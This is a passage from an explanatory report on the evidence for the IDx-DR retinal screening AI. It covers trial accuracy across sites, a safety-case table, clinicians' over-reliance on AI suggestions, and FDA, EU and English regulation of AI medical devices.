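The low Polish specificity is harder to explain. The false-alarm rate was about three times that of the original trial, so more than half of the patients IDx-DR marked for referral didn't need one. The patients, the graders and perhaps the software differed between the two studies. The paper gives IDx-DR's version number as a placeholder, "vx.y.z", so a developer couldn't use the result as evidence about a particular version.

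The share of patients who get a result depends on the procedure as well as the software. The German hospital didn't use drops to widen pupils or let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected, and only 63.4% of patients got a result. In the original trial, 64.7% got a result from the first set of photographs, and retakes and drops raised the share to 96%.

The German patients without a result were also older and had smaller pupils, and cataracts often spoiled the photographs. Hospital staff also used a second camera model, and failed to get a complete set of images from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with it. The photographer's experience mattered too, as one medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a 196-day break.

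### Why a car maker can't run the same trial

According to Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018), the organisers of the IDx-DR trial raised $22 million to complete it. That is a lot for a small company, but the trial took only six months and directly measured the error that matters most. It was feasible because nearly a quarter of the participants had the disease, each diagnosis could be confirmed in one visit, and the acceptable miss rate was far higher than it would be for a pedestrian detector.

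Cars have an advantage after release, though, because a manufacturer can fit the same cameras to every vehicle, while each clinic has its own equipment, staff and patients. The trial covered ten practices over half a year. The Polish and German results, like the pneumonia model's results at different hospitals, show why a good trial can't replace checks at each new site.

### The evidence as a safety case

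The FDA's summary contains most of the parts of a safety case but leaves much of the argument connecting them unstated. Picardi and colleagues' pattern, which grew out of the York group's earlier work on retinal diagnosis, makes it easier to see what each result supports. The top claim would be that IDx-DR, used as intended, refers patients with more than mild retinopathy reliably enough to be acceptably safe.

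| Claim | Evidence for IDx-DR | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It finds the disease | 173 of 198 cases in the trial | Results for later versions |
| Staff can take usable photographs | 96% of patients got a result | Results from clinics without drops or retakes |
| The result doesn't depend on who takes the photographs | 24 patients, three operators, two cameras of one model | Worn or dirty cameras, and any other model |
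| It works for every group | No significant difference in sensitivity by age, sex or race | Enough cases in small groups |
| Small disturbances don't change the result | Repeat photographs of the same 24 patients | Tests with measured blur, glare and compression |
| People act correctly on the result | Training and warnings | Follow-up of referred patients |
| Updates don't make it worse | A protocol for changes | Tests on new patients |

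The trial supports the first two claims well. Its evidence on differences between groups is weaker, because "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few patients to detect one. Only 12 of the 819 people in the analysis were Asian, and about three of them had the disease if it was as common among them as in the rest. On the same assumption, about 56 of the 231 Black participants had it, which is still so few that a sensitivity of 87% could be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Only 19 patients had swelling at the centre of the retina on the thickness scan. IDx-DR flagged 16 of them, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 97%.

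Picardi and colleagues give the example of a system for British hospitals that use four models of MRI machine. The developer must show that the training data includes scans from all four. The developer also needs the system's error rate on each machine, because including a machine's scans in the training data doesn't guarantee good results on it.

Robustness has the least support. Abràmoff and colleagues cite research suggesting that separate, partly redundant detectors resist small changes to an image better, but the trial didn't test this. The FDA's summary mentions unit, integration and system tests, and protection against malware and loss of data integrity. It doesn't mention neuron coverage, a mutation score, an adversarial attack or a formal proof. A reader of the public record can't base any of the seven claims on these four kinds of evidence. IDx may still have done such work, since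 the summary is much shorter than the confidential submission and may leave it out. One device also can't show what other developers submit.

The most useful addition would probably be a small test in which the developer photographs the same patients with a slightly dirty lens, a smaller pupil or a different compression setting, and counts how often the result changes or the quality check rejects the images.

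### Missed second findings

An eye specialist who looks for retinopathy may also notice other eye problems. IDx-DR only looks for retinopathy, and a patient may wrongly take its negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

In the trial, the expert readers saw an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. IDx-DR didn't flag six of them, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. It also didn't flag 13 of 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. It reported retinopathy in the people it did flag, so their referral was partly luck.

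The FDA addressed this hazard with warnings on the label, which states that the device doesn't screen for glaucoma and that patients should still see an eye specialist for that. The warning works only if the doctor passes it on and the patient sees the specialist. If a patient stops going to yearly eye examinations because the device found nothing, the device could delay a glaucoma diagnosis even when its result is correct. A safety case should include this hazard and, if possible, evidence on how many patients skip the examination.

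### Who acts on the result?

A correct positive result helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a randomised trial in which 25 young people had a positive AI result, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. If adults attended at the same rate, a system with 87% sensitivity would get only 56% of people with the disease to a specialist. Raising sensitivity to 92% would add about three percentage points, while raising attendance to 80% would add 14.

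The comparison with current practice is still favourable. In the same trial's control group, only 22% completed an eye examination after the usual referral. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes an American study of adults in which 35.5% of patients screened with IDx-DR attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of the others. That study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

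These figures support an argument that the device does good, since patients often wouldn't be examined at all without it. They don't measure how many people keep their sight. A 2026 review, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, notes that most studies of AI for retinal images measure accuracy, not what happens to patients.

Responsibility for errors also changes when no clinician reads the images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. The liability gives the company a financial reason to learn about cases the system misses, although doctors who ignore a positive result are a separate problem.

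### When a clinician reads the image too

Most imaging devices assist a clinician instead of replacing one, so their developers usually run a reader study. A group of radiologists reads the same set of images with and without the software, often several weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. Developers need to know how accurate the radiologist and the software are together, which can't be calculated from their separate scores.

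The main danger is that clinicians rely too much on the system. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% of the time with correct suggestions and 46% with wrong ones.

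The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so the effect in a clinic may be smaller. Even so, a developer can't treat the radiologist as an independent safeguard. Suppose a model misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 2%. But if the radiologist overlooks 60% of the cancers in scans the model has marked as healthy, together they miss 6%.

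Radiologists can also perform better in a reader study than in practice, because the study normally contains many more cancers than a screening clinic sees, and people who expect to find something look harder. The developer should therefore also measure disagreement between clinicians and the software after release, particularly how often clinicians overrule it and whether they are right to do so.

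### Risk management under ISO 14971

Medical-device makers in most countries manage risk according to the international standard ISO 14971. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares each risk with criteria it has set in advance. It then reduces the risks, judges whether the benefits outweigh what remains, and keeps collecting information after release. The standard doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable.

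It does rank the ways of reducing a risk. The manufacturer should first try a safer design, then protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. By this ranking, IDx-DR's automatic quality check is a stronger control than an instruction to take sharp photographs, and the glaucoma warning is the weakest kind. A clinic would control that hazard better by automatically booking an eye examination for every patient.

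### FDA guidance and pre-agreed changes

The FDA doesn't ask for a safety case for diagnostic software. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so it took the "De Novo" route, where the test, according to FDA guidance, is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Later retinal devices could instead show substantial equivalence to IDx-DR. But the FDA has recommended since 2014 that infusion pump manufacturers organise their evidence as safety cases, so American regulators have experience reading them.

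In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA asks developers to describe their data, report performance for relevant groups of patients and plan how they will monitor the device in use. The section on security covers attacks that alter an input to cause a wrong answer, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy under such attacks.

Changes to a model are a particular difficulty, because every retraining creates a new device in a sense. IDx-DR's 2018 protocol defined which changes were large enough to require a new submission. American law has since gone further. Under a 2022 amendment, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

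1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from one more camera.
2. A protocol that states which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and which results the new version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effect on one another.

For a retinal device, the protocol might require at least 280 diseased patients photographed with the new camera, a sensitivity significantly above 85%, and no loss of accuracy on the old camera. If the new version does not meet these requirements, the manufacturer keeps the old one in service. The protocol also sets the threshold before anyone sees the results.

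The choice of test data is a weak point. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes an update that the FDA cleared in 2022 based on images from patients in the original trial. The updated version's sensitivity was 87.7% and its specificity 90.1%, almost the same as before. Re-using the images makes the versions easy to compare, but each re-use weakens the evidence, as with weekly tests on the same images. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new study at eight sites in 2023 for a version with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye, a change clearly large enough to need one.

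### European and British rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the class of diagnostic software depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. In all but the lowest class, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the device. Hunfeld and colleagues list IDx-DR as class IIa, the second-lowest of four. The manufacturer must provide technical documentation, a risk-management file and an evaluation of the clinical evidence, and must keep monitoring the device. The regulation doesn't require these documents to form a single explicit argument.

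The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in devices that a notified body has to assess. For example, people who oversee the system must be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it, and developers must take suitable measures against adversarial examples. The Act also allows changes that the developer specified in advance and the first assessment covered. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main source of requirements. The European Commission has also proposed that most of the AI Act's duties should not apply directly to medical devices.

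England comes closest to requiring a safety case. Two National Health Service standards for health software require clinical safety case reports. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to write one about the product, and DCB0160 requires the hospital or other organisation that installs it to write one about its local use. The second report is useful for machine learning because a hospital knows its own scanners and patients better than the manufacturer does. However, many hospitals may lack the staff to do more than repeat the manufacturer's claims. The British device regulator, the MHRA, also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test ways to gather evidence for AI devices.

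| Rules | Status of a safety case |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Not required, but its hazard records can supply much of the content |
| FDA, diagnostic imaging software | Not required |
| FDA, infusion pumps | Recommended |
| EU Medical Device Regulation and AI Act | Not required by name |
| English standards for health software | Required from the manufacturer and the organisation that installs it |

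Paterson and colleagues count medical devices among the fields whose rules require safety cases, but for imaging software this depends heavily on the country.

### Validation and recalls of authorised devices

The IDx-DR trial is better evidence than most authorised devices have. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices in *Nature Medicine*. For 126, the developers reported only retrospective studies, which use images that clinics had already collected. The summaries of 93 devices didn't report an evaluation at more than one site. In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 devices in the same journal and found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

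Companies can give the FDA test data that they keep from the public, so a device with no published tests may still have been tested. But a hospital can't use that data to judge whether the device suits its patients.

In a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. As with Waymo's cars, a recall may mean only a software update, and a manufacturer that monitors its device closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't.

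Recalls are also a poor way to detect a gradual loss of sensitivity, because a missed case produces no error message. A clinic could have specialists re-examine a random sample of patients with negative results. Suppose 4% of these results are normally wrong, as in the IDx-DR trial, and a new camera doubles the figure to 8%. If the clinic checks 100 patients a year and investigates when it finds eight errors, it has about an even chance of noticing the change in the first year. If several clinics pool checks on 500 patients and investigate at 28 errors, the chance rises to about 98%.
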